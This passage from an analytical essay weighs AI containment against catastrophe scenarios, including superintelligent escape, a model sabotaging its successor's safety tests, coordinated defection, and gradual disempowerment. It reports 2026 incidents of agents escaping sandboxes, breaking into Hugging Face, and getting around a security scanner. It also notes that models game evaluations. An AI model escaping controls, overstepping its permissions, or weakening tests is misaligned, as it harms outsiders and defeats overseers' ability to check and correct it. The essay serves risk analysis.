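The result is different when several safeguards protect the same route, as in OpenAI's layered approach. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they always coincide. A shared fault can therefore make layers on one route far less effective, while making little difference to the total risk across barriers on separate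 routes.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. In one failure mode, developers can't or won't bear the "safety tax", the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe. Dung and Mai did not study containment, but the same reluctance could affect every containment boundary at once. A company that won't pay to isolate its training is unlikely to pay for strict limits on its internal agents.

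The routes may also depend on a common cause. Suppose there is a 25% chance that advanced models develop dangerous goals, and that each of the four routes has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if they do and no chance if they don't. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 18.5%, the figure for independent routes, to 14.8%, because the catastrophes now tend to occur in the same cases. That total would be 5% if the routes always succeeded or failed together and 20% if no two could happen in the same case, so adding up their probabilities without accounting for overlap could overstate the total by up to a factor of four.

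A more worrying kind of dependence is between how dangerous a system is and how well it can break out. The example assumes that a limit fails one time in five for every system. But the systems most able to cause a catastrophe are probably also better than average at getting past limits. If the limits fail 60% of the time in the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, each route has a 3% chance of leading to one, and the total is 11.5%. A developer that observed a failure rate of one in five across all its models could greatly overestimate how well its limits protect against catastrophe.

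Closing one route can also raise the risk from another. A fault that would have appeared during connected training might instead appear after the company has connected the model to internal systems. If isolation cut the risk from the training route from 5% to 1% but raised the risk from the internal route from 5% to 9%, the total risk would be 18.7%, slightly worse than with no containment. That is an extreme case, since developers can also use the time in isolation to find the fault.

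### Is catastrophe a chain, or is survival?

People disagreed about how to combine such probabilities before the question of missing containment arose. A conjunctive argument requires all of its claims to be true, while a disjunctive argument requires only one.

Carlsmith's estimate is the best-known conjunctive one. He assessed how likely it was that highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

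| Carlsmith's premise (2021) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in harmful ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do so, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
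| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these is about 5%. Carlsmith called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also said the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

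Nate Soares argued in 2022 that ruin from advanced AI is disjunctive, meaning that failure at any of several points could be enough to cause it. He listed more than a dozen things that would have to go right. He said the world would need a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, researchers would need to solve alignment, and the organisation that first builds the technology would need to recognise a real solution and act on warnings. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published in 2023 by MIRI, the research institute that Soares leads, repeats the claim that many paths lead to disaster for every path that leads to a good outcome.

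In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objected to what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. He argued that people who want to seem reasonable avoid giving any single step a very high probability, so a longer list of steps produces a lower answer. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, while three give 12.5%. When Soares used a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, he got 77%. He then treated survival as a chain of steps. If survival requires at least twenty years to prepare (50%), an easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), humanity's chance of surviving is 22.5%.

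Carlsmith answered that some claims do need many things to go a certain way, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, get hit by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill is in splitting an argument into steps that are actually separate. He also doubted that humanity needs everything on Soares's list, since a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy problem.

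That seems to be the best reply to the survival chain, and it works against the catastrophe chain too. Either side can make an outcome look less likely by treating unnecessary steps as necessary. Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. He remains pessimistic because he thinks this competence is low, citing the American government's response to COVID. One critic objected that his list relies on an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat us.

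Soares's argument does not rest on containment alone. His list does not include a sandbox, and the closest items concern keeping the technology from leaking to other groups, which is access restriction. MIRI's ten reasons include how quickly AI could surpass human scientists, the lack of a known solution to alignment and our inability to inspect what a model is thinking. All of those problems would remain even if every developer contained its systems. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also has no premise about containment, though it assumes that early systems will be capable enough to kill everyone if they want to. How capable they would have to be depends partly on what they have access to.

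Containment affects Carlsmith's estimate through his existing third premise, to which he assigned 40%. He thought it might turn out to be fairly easy to prevent harmful power-seeking if people kept "realistic levels of control" over what systems could do after deployment and the circumstances they faced, but he left open how often they would. If developers give up much of that control, 40% is too low. Raising it to 60%, an illustrative figure, and leaving the other premises unchanged would lift the total from about 5% to 7.7%.

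The two approaches can describe the same situation. Each route in the worked example is a chain of conditions that must all be met. The system has to be dangerous, find an opportunity and keep going until it is too late for people to stop it. There are several such chains, and any one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. Without containment, some of them have one fewer condition. Carlsmith and Soares would still disagree about the remaining conditions. Soares expects a sufficiently capable system to meet nearly all of them, while Carlsmith thinks people would have a fair chance of correcting the problem along the way.

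## Which catastrophe scenarios each boundary would interrupt

Writers on AI risk have described several catastrophes in enough detail to ask which of the four boundaries would interrupt each one.

### How bad a loss of control can be

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It was unclear whether this included a system that people could still stop, but only at enormous cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes such a system, because its definition covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly as well as cases where it is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction, since people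 might survive with little say over their future.

According to the 2025 edition, loss of control requires a future system that can undermine human control and that uses this ability, either because somebody designed it to or because of a technical fault. Breaking out of a sandbox is only one way to undermine control. Some experts found loss of control implausible, some expected it, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention.

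Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to put such scenarios on a common scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios found |
|---|---|---|
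| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion figure is the threshold the US government set in 2011 for counting a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop, so their scale can't distinguish a disaster that ends in a day from one that does equal damage over ten years. The difference matters for containment because people can still close a channel halfway through a slow disaster.

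Stix and colleagues group the limits they recommend under deployment context (what a system is for and where it runs), affordances (the resources through which it can act) and permissions (what it may do with those resources). For example, an agent connected to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them. They single out critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as contexts where a fault could do severe damage or spread before anyone can respond. They would never give an AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

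### A superintelligence with a narrow channel

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could use almost any working connection to the world to become independent of human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology. In this scenario, the system persuades or pays someone to carry out a task whose purpose they do not understand, and the task produces a technology that the system controls and people could not have invented. The system then kills everyone before anyone knows there is a conflict.

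His account is the closest to the classic takeover story, but not every version of it requires the system to escape. In some versions, the system gains unauthorised access to the internet. In one, its makers have authorised it to build the technology, and in another it manipulates people through a channel they may have opened themselves.

If isolation during training held, it would block the catastrophe scenarios that begin with unauthorised access, but it would do much less about the others. Yudkowsky thinks a system much smarter than people could probably cause a catastrophe just by producing outputs that they look at. A model's output can go unread during training, but someone has to read it for the model to be useful, as Chalmers said of his leakproof world.

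Yudkowsky accepts that boxing can work on relatively weak systems. To explain why it fails on strong ones, he imagines showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. He argues that people understand their own minds about as poorly, so they can't list the ways a superintelligence might influence them. He also doubts that developers can learn enough from boxed, weaker systems, because a system may not show some faults, such as deceiving the developers about its aims, until it is capable enough to benefit from them.

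This scenario requires more of the AI than any of the others, and much of the doubt about it is over whether a single system would get so far ahead. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, opens *What failure looks like* (2019) by saying that failure probably won't look like a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He expects society to deploy AI fairly broadly first. He concedes that very fast progress would bring his expectations closer to that picture, so the disagreement is partly about speed. If capabilities rise over several years, other AIs will be nearly as capable, and people will probably have seen weaker systems try something similar and fail.

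Yudkowsky's step from intelligence to new physical technology is also hard to check, because it depends on what an imagined system could work out without long experiments. He points out that critics doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, until DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. The example is a good reason to be wary of calling a problem unsolvable, but it does not show that the remaining problems are equally easy.

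### An AI that subverts its own developer

Christiano notes that with fast progress the problems he describes could occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. Suppose a company uses a model to write most of the code that trains and tests the next one. The model has an aim its developers did not intend and has learned not to show it. It weakens some tests and leaves out some inconvenient results, so the successor passes its safety review with a fault the review should have caught. The company then gives the successor more of the work, which makes the generation after that even harder to check.

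To build a flaw into its successor, the model would need roughly the skill of a good research engineer, and it would have to conceal its aim for months. It would not have to escape, because the company gives it access to the code for its work. An air gap around the whole laboratory would not help either, since staff would release the flawed successor themselves.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) describes a cruder version, in which a company's AIs make its computers appear busy with profitable work while using them for their own purposes.

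Internal use is the boundary that matters in both versions. A company could bar a model from changing the tests that its successor must pass, and let it propose but not apply changes to training code. Using a second AI to check the first is less safe than it sounds. Christiano argues that a checker works only if it understands more than the systems it is checking. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the checkers have to be AI systems too, and they may develop the same fault. Yudkowsky thinks that two sufficiently advanced systems might cooperate with each other instead of with the people who set one to watch the other.

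It is doubtful that a model could pass on its goals to a successor, because neither it nor its developers would have a reliable way to give a new model a chosen set of goals. Sabotage is easier, because it only requires making the successor worse or less well tested. But the resulting fault would not necessarily serve the first model's purpose, and engineers would notice some faults as poor performance.

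### Deployed systems that turn on people together

In the second of the two stories in Christiano's essay, developers train AI by searching through huge numbers of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. A system that seeks influence for itself will also score well, since good performance is how it gets more responsibility. Companies deploy such systems widely, and the systems are useful for a long time. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People understand the general problem but cannot agree on how large the risk is, and fixing the problem is expensive.

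Eventually society depends on these systems so much that it could not recover if many failed at once. Christiano expects the catastrophe during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail under the strain and others follow. Influence-seeking systems then stop behaving well, because they now have more to gain from the aftermath than from looking helpful.

Karnofsky argues that such systems would not have to be smarter than people if there were enough of them. He supposes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years in total. The developer could therefore run roughly 300 million copies, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population,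 for a year without buying more computers.

These copies don't need to escape at first, because companies put them to work throughout the economy. They need something like an escape later, when they try to secure computers that people can't switch off. Karnofsky contrasts this with a world in which people are cautious and run very few human-level AIs. In that world, a single AI would have to escape before it could copy itself. Karnofsky still thinks the cautious world is in many ways more dangerous, because an AI that did escape would find plenty of computing power and few rivals.

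Limits in products could interrupt the version in which AI is widely deployed, especially limits on which systems may control weapons, electricity or large sums of money. One company's restraint achieves little if its competitors supply the same customers, since the danger comes from society's total dependence on AI. Christiano also mentions that if safety work is good at stopping small failures, people may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

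The scenario depends on many systems defecting at about the same time. Critics find this hard to believe because the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have a reason to police each other. Critics add that a mass defection isn't likely just because we couldn't recover from it, since we also couldn't recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day. Defenders answer that rebels don't always need an agreement. When central authority broke down in early twentieth-century China, many military commanders made themselves warlords because they saw others doing it.

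In this essay, Karnofsky assumes that AIs would want to overthrow people and asks whether they could. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals could lead a system to seek influence, which makes the problem more likely. But developers change their models gradually, so a model might acquire roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to pursue influence successfully.

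### People hand over decisions and cannot take them back

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without any AI system plotting against people. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their income and with it their influence as workers and customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

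Each step makes sense for whoever takes it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets its AI decide. Companies can copy an AI for the price of computing power, whereas a person needs years of training, and employing people brings taxes and safety rules that do not apply to AI. Once firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, so the change happens sooner. People might try to use the state to protect their position, but by then the companies that profit from AI have more money to influence it.

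In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities although the economy is growing.

Christiano had told a similar story in the first half of his essay. In it, AI makes measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, much easier to pursue than the goals people really have, such as less crime. People notice the difference and correct it for a while, until the system becomes too complicated. He doubts there would be a moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong.

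The AI in this scenario has to be better value than people at most kinds of work, but it does not have to deceive anyone or break into anything. None of the four boundaries stops the process, because people grant all the access deliberately, often with good reason. Limits in products could slow it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single agent or event causes this kind of harm, and concludes that much of the response has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their livelihoods. A law that reserves certain decisions for people would therefore help more than a sandbox. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain.

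*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. That assumption is questionable. If millions of people lost their incomes, companies would lose customers and governments would face unrest, and either could slow AI development before the change became irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection, since they expect the pressures on the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another, but they do not show that this reinforcement would always be stronger than the backlash. People might also use AI to understand what was happening to them, which would make the loss of understanding that Christiano describes less likely.

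### Stolen or published weights

Once somebody outside the developer has a model's weights, they decide what limits to put on that copy. They can use it to harm people deliberately, or give it wide access and leave it unsupervised. In the second case, a capable enough copy could cause harm in any of the ways described so far.

An AI can contribute to a catastrophe through misuse without having its own aims or being able to escape, because a person supplies the aim and the access. It only has to extend that person's abilities far enough to make the catastrophe possible. An unsupervised copy would need to be much more capable to cause a catastrophe by itself, since nobody would be directing it towards one.

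Yudkowsky argues that one careful developer cannot solve the problem because others will gain the same capability. In his illustration, the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, and two years later five others can too. If the leader holds back, it gains time but does not remove the deadline. He does not derive these numbers, but his argument requires only that less careful people eventually catch up.

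Access restriction interrupts scenarios in which people steal a model's weights or download published ones, but only if it works before anyone makes a copy. Limits on traffic leaving the data centre also help against theft. Publishing weights involves no escape, because the developer has given everyone access. Theft involves people breaking in, unless the model copies itself out, which would be an escape in the ordinary sense.

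It is often unclear how much a model adds to a malicious person's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices developing biological weapons. Such results are much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models provide this help. An attacker also needs materials, practical skill and time, which the weights do not provide. Even perfect security for the weights would delay misuse only until open models are as capable.

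### An agent with no hostile aim

Suppose an agent with an ordinary task and broad permissions meets an obstacle, or loses track of an instruction, and does something nobody authorised. If the agent is connected to an important system, the damage spreads before anyone reacts. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a small example.

An agent can lose track of its limits during a long task. When it produces more text than it can keep in view, its software compresses the earlier part, and the limits can be lost. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which agents went out of control on legitimate, solvable tasks after this happened. Restoring the limits eliminated the failures, and compression did no harm when it preserved the limits.

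This suggests that a developer should make sure its agents keep their instructions. It is another argument for fixed permissions, such as the one that would have saved Summer Yue's inbox. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that in 45 of 81 control failures involving systems with relatively little autonomy, the failed control relied on the same means that people used to instruct the system. One example is a journalist who kept asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to go back to ordinary searches while it declared its love for him. Microsoft eventually limited the length of conversations, which worked regardless of what the chatbot said.

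Other agents have continued despite knowing enough to stop. *AI Safety* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's three breaches an older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, and that in another a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. The newer model's behaviour is encouraging, but limiting the models' network access would have protected the organisations from both.

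Impossible tasks do not explain all of these failures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) classifies the tasks in the British institute's July 2026 tests as infeasible. But it classifies the contest task as feasible, and OpenAI's long-running model published its results without permission during that contest. The paper also reports conflicting evidence on whether letting a model reason for longer makes it more likely to overstep. One study found no unauthorised use of tools in 840 runs, whether the models reasoned a little or as much as they could. In OpenAI's report on its own agents, more of them joined activity outside their task as reasoning increased.

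This kind of failure doesn't require advanced capability. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's entire database in 2025 after being told not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They also distinguish misaligned goals from a "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended. In their example, early GPT models were asked what a rare string of characters meant and explained the word "distribute" instead. An equally odd fault could kill people if it occurred in a system that selects military targets rather than in a chat window.

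These failures have been small so far. Even $15 million, the highest estimate of the computing costs of investigating the July break-in, is about 1% of the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control. Backups and ordinary access rules can limit much of the damage. To cause a catastrophe, a mistake would have to spread through systems that people could not shut down or repair in time.

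Stix and colleagues expect people to give agents access to such systems anyway, because it will be profitable. They call the result a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Because nobody can rule out a malfunction forever, they conclude that a loss of control would very probably follow eventually. But that depends on how fast safeguards improve compared with the systems, which they do not estimate. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1% a year, a disaster becomes more likely than not within 69 years. If better safeguards halve the chance every year, starting from 1%, the total chance never exceeds 2%.

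Containment is also best suited to this scenario. Strict settings in testing, internal use and products would each prevent some of these accidents, and an agent that is not trying to escape is less likely to look for a way around them.

### Which scenarios current evidence bears on

The incidents of 2026 are most relevant to the scenario of an agent with no hostile aim. They show that agents exceed their instructions and can do real damage to outsiders, but not that the damage would grow into a catastrophe.

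The evidence is indirect for the subverted developer and for the deployed systems that turn on people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that models distinguish between tests and real use more often than they used to, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations. Both scenarios need a system that behaves well while people are checking it, but a model can have this ability without any hidden aim. Some of the summer's incidents also involved many agents working together, which weakens the objection that AI systems could not coordinate. But those agents shared a task and a test environment, and there is no sign that lasting power was one of their goals.

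On misuse, the same report finds growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. These attacks may not have involved stolen or published weights, since an attacker can also use a model through an ordinary account.

Gradual disempowerment would show up in economic figures before it showed up in any incident. A lasting fall in labour's share of national income, with no matching rise in what people receive by other means, would be much better evidence of it than the number of people using AI. According to the report, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much people depended on these systems.

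We can't learn much from incidents so far about a superintelligence with a narrow channel. Yudkowsky would say we should expect this, because in his account nobody would survive the first clear case. He may be right, but people then have to judge his scenario almost entirely by argument.

In the table, "main" marks the boundary where a strict limit would do most to interrupt the scenario. "Granted" means the scenario is possible only because somebody gave the system access on purpose.

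| Scenario | Training and testing | Use inside the developer | Products | Who may use or copy the model | Escape needed, or access granted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence with a narrow channel | Main, but only while the barrier holds | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Escape in some versions, granted in others |
| AI that subverts its own developer | Little effect | Main | None | None | Granted |
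| Deployed systems that turn on people together | Little effect | Some effect | Main | Some effect | Granted at first; the systems must later avoid shutdown |
| People hand over decisions | None | Little effect | Slows it down | Little effect | Granted |
| Stolen or published weights | Some effect against theft | Some effect against theft | None | Main | Granted if published; theft or escape if not |
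| Agent with no hostile aim | Main for accidents in tests | Main for accidents at work | Main for customers' agents | Little effect | Usually granted; escape in some tests |

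## How much safety containment would add

Matching each scenario to a boundary assumes that a strict limit would hold and would not create new dangers. People who think containment matters little deny one of these assumptions or say the effort would do more good elsewhere. Their objections apply to systems of very different ability, so someone can accept one for a superintelligence but reject it for the agents of 2026.

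### Acting through Alice

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a box can't be both useful and safe. Their example is Alice, the only person allowed to talk to an imagined AI. When she follows instructions she doesn't fully understand, she lets the AI act in the outside world. This would be true even if nobody could manipulate her, though people often take the example to be about persuasion, as the AI-box experiment was.

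The argument depends on whether Alice can check what she is building. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her task to examining a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong reason to trick her. If the comparison is right, a box that lets out one useful invention gives little more protection than no box.

However, some answers are much easier to check than to find. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified it. Mathematicians can therefore accept the proof without trusting Claude. An AI whose only output went to such a checker would be useful to mathematicians and have very little influence over anything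 else.

Nobody has a comparable checker for a new drug or a new kind of factory. Laboratory tests would reveal many harmful effects, but perhaps not one that a hostile designer had carefully hidden. The Alice argument is therefore strong for physical technology beyond human science and weak for formal proofs.

A developer can also limit how much information a boxed system passes to staff. Some safety researchers suggest automated tests that report a single number. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information, while a page of English carries well over a thousand. This gives the system much less opportunity to influence a reader. These researchers conclude that, once models are capable enough, a developer should reduce the number of people who read a model's output, because each reader is another person it might persuade. These limits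 also mean that staff learn less about the system they are testing.

### The undecidability result

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) claims that containment is impossible in principle. A journal published a version in 2021, and people sometimes cite the paper as proof that no form of containment can work. Its argument rests on Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

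The proof is short:

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that can say, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. T can't harm anyone by itself, because it has no connection to the outside world. The new program therefore does harm exactly when T stops.
4. By judging the new program, the checker would also reveal whether T stops. It could do this for every T, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker exists.

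This rules out a perfect checker. The paper calls a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A sandbox is much cruder and blocks all traffic to the outside, harmful or not, so its designers don't have to predict what the program would have done. The proof even assumes that isolation works, since it treats T as harmless because T is cut off from the world.

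The result also doesn't apply to a checker that is allowed to be overcautious. Such a checker could block every program it can't confirm is harmless, which would block many harmless programs but let no harmful one through. Time limits help too, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss one way around their theorem. Engineers can prove that some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, behave correctly. The paper rules this out for a superintelligence, which would be fully programmable and would take the state of the world as its input, and that seems right. But engineers can instead apply the method to the barrier, which may be a fairly simple program. The proof would cover only the channels the engineers had thought to describe, so it would miss Lampson's covert channels.

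A problem that cannot be solved in general may also still be solvable in many particular cases. The paper illustrates the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best one known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had settled whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases, although no general method can exist for deciding whether a program will stop.

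We cannot infer from the theorem how often a well-built sandbox will fail against a particular agent. The theorem also does not become more relevant as AI improves, because ordinary programming languages are already general enough for it to apply. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs on connected machines without a formal guarantee of safety.

### Time and warning

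An imperfect barrier can still help if staff notice attempts to get past it. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 20% chance of noticing each attempt, independent of the others. A system that succeeds on its first attempt would get out unnoticed 80% of the time, while one that needs ten attempts would do so about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A more capable system is more dangerous and also needs fewer attempts, so staff are less likely to notice any of them.

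The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff showed plenty of warning signs. In the contest case, it spent about an hour getting past the sandbox. In another case, a security scanner blocked it as it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI says the model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. The scanner did not stop the model, but it led the model to do something that any reader of the transcript could recognise as wrong.

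Barriers also make monitoring easier. A service that only fetches software has a fairly regular pattern of traffic, so another program can suspend a job when the pattern changes. According to Business Today, OpenAI now uses probes that detect patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models that examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents that can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. The early alert in OpenAI's replay of the July incident followed an escape from the sandbox, and there would have been no escape to detect if the connection had been open.

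Yudkowsky and Soares's position is therefore strongest for a system that would escape containment on its first attempt, or whose useful output nobody can check. Leaving such a system uncontained adds almost nothing to the risk, as in the hypothetical example where limits fail 95% of the time. Leaving an agent uncontained adds much more risk if containment would force it to spend an hour visibly trying to escape.

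### Is a boxed, unaligned system worse than it looks?

In a 2022 debate among AI safety researchers, one participant objected to containment because, in their view, laboratories hoped to get ahead by boxing powerful systems instead of solving alignment. A laboratory that does this depends on the box never failing, because a single leak would be catastrophic. Having a box might also lead the laboratory's managers to think they can safely keep a system they should never have built.

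Another participant doubted that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic planned to rely heavily on boxes, and thought that only a small minority at DeepMind gave them much thought. On this reading, the labs wanted to isolate a model during training so that it would turn out aligned, and to connect it afterwards. They did not plan to keep a hostile system contained and use it for work.

OpenAI says its current policy relies on containing models that may be unaligned, but only until they pass a review. Containment that has to last for weeks is much easier to engineer than containment that has to last forever.

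The weeks of isolation help only if the developer uses them well. The developer could start with quick automated tests, then look for signs of deception with more informative tools, and retrain or shelve any model that fails. Isolation only postpones the danger if managers are going to release the model whatever the tests find.

If a developer already has an unaligned system, running it outside a box is plainly worse than running it inside one, so the objection must be about how boxes change developers' behaviour. In OpenAI's July test, for example, the company had removed the model's guardrails because it trusted the sandbox. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a box cuts each dangerous system's chance of causing a catastrophe from 5% to 1%. A developer who would have run one such system in the open, but feels safe enough to run six in boxes, raises the total risk from 5% to 1 − 0.99⁶,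 or about 5.9%. With fewer than six boxed systems, the total stays below 5%.

The participant who warned about boxes also disliked training models on the live internet. Training there seems likely to reward models for acting independently, and their actions can have permanent effects, which makes supervision hard. The warning about boxes is therefore an argument against using a barrier to justify building something that would be catastrophic if the barrier failed, not an argument against offline training.

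That makes it strongest for systems that could cause a catastrophe after one escape. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, but the damage was repairable. Containing a system that could do irreparable harm would be safer than running it openly, but not building it would be safer still. Someone who compares containment only with running the system openly will overestimate how much safety the world loses when developers don't contain their systems.

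### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger models, which it calls iterative deployment, makes AI safer. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt and to decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the case for caution depends on how suddenly AI improves. If AGI arrived in one jump, developers could only practise for that moment, and it would make sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says it took this approach when it initially withheld GPT-2. If AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

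Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post subtly pushes OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. People who want to wait will rarely have such evidence. OpenAI itself says that tests before release miss failures that only appear in use.

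The best evidence from 2026 for iterative deployment is the case of the long-running model, whose faults emerged only in a limited trial among employees. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The same day, it established that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

That break-in happened during a test, so it didn't result from releasing a product to the public. But it shows that a developer can harm outsiders before it has released anything to learn from. Hugging Face and the other affected organisations had not agreed to take part. The stakes were low compared with a catastrophe, though probably significant for the staff who had to clean up.

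OpenAI's experience also weakens this argument as a case against containment. After the failures, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and took frontier training offline. It had learned about the long-running model while the model was partly contained: few people could use it, and OpenAI monitored it and could withdraw access. A developer that starts with strict limits and loosens them in stages, as Chalmers recommended for virtual worlds, seems able to get most of the benefit of gradual release.

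Some people combine this view with Yudkowsky and Soares's and conclude that containment is unnecessary while systems are weak and useless once they are strong. That is consistent only if systems go almost directly from harmless to unstoppable. If AI improves continuously, as OpenAI expects, there should be a period when agents can do serious damage but a well-tested barrier still holds or gives a warning. The agents of 2026 may be near the start of that period.

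Gradual release may also be ending for the strongest models, because people at OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing whether to keep them internal. Exame reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November for limiting the advance of the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. If developers use these models only internally, their staff will keep learning, but the rest of society won't get the practice that OpenAI originally promised.

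The case for learning through release is strongest for systems whose mistakes people can notice and reverse, such as the chatbots of 2023. Open access to those systems added little risk and may have reduced later risk by exposing faults early. That doesn't mean open access to a model that can break into other companies would also add little risk.

### If others have similar models

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (August 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that attempts to control AI are futile, including restricted access, export controls, blocked queries, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research. He said that most of these measures are national, many don't affect models that people run on their own computers, and none accounts for how fast AI is developing elsewhere. He thinks any American lead is only a few months, and he wants the best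 AI used for defence.

Schneier's evidence is that weaker or freely available models can already do much of what the restricted ones can. The Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding software flaws, with a more sophisticated harness, the software that directs a model and connects it to tools. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just published Kimi K3, which he says rivals American models in performance. Schneier concludes that many models could have carried out the July attack. That goes further than the Aisle result, because finding a flaw is only part of breaking into a company. But his argument only requires that other models match the restricted ones soon.

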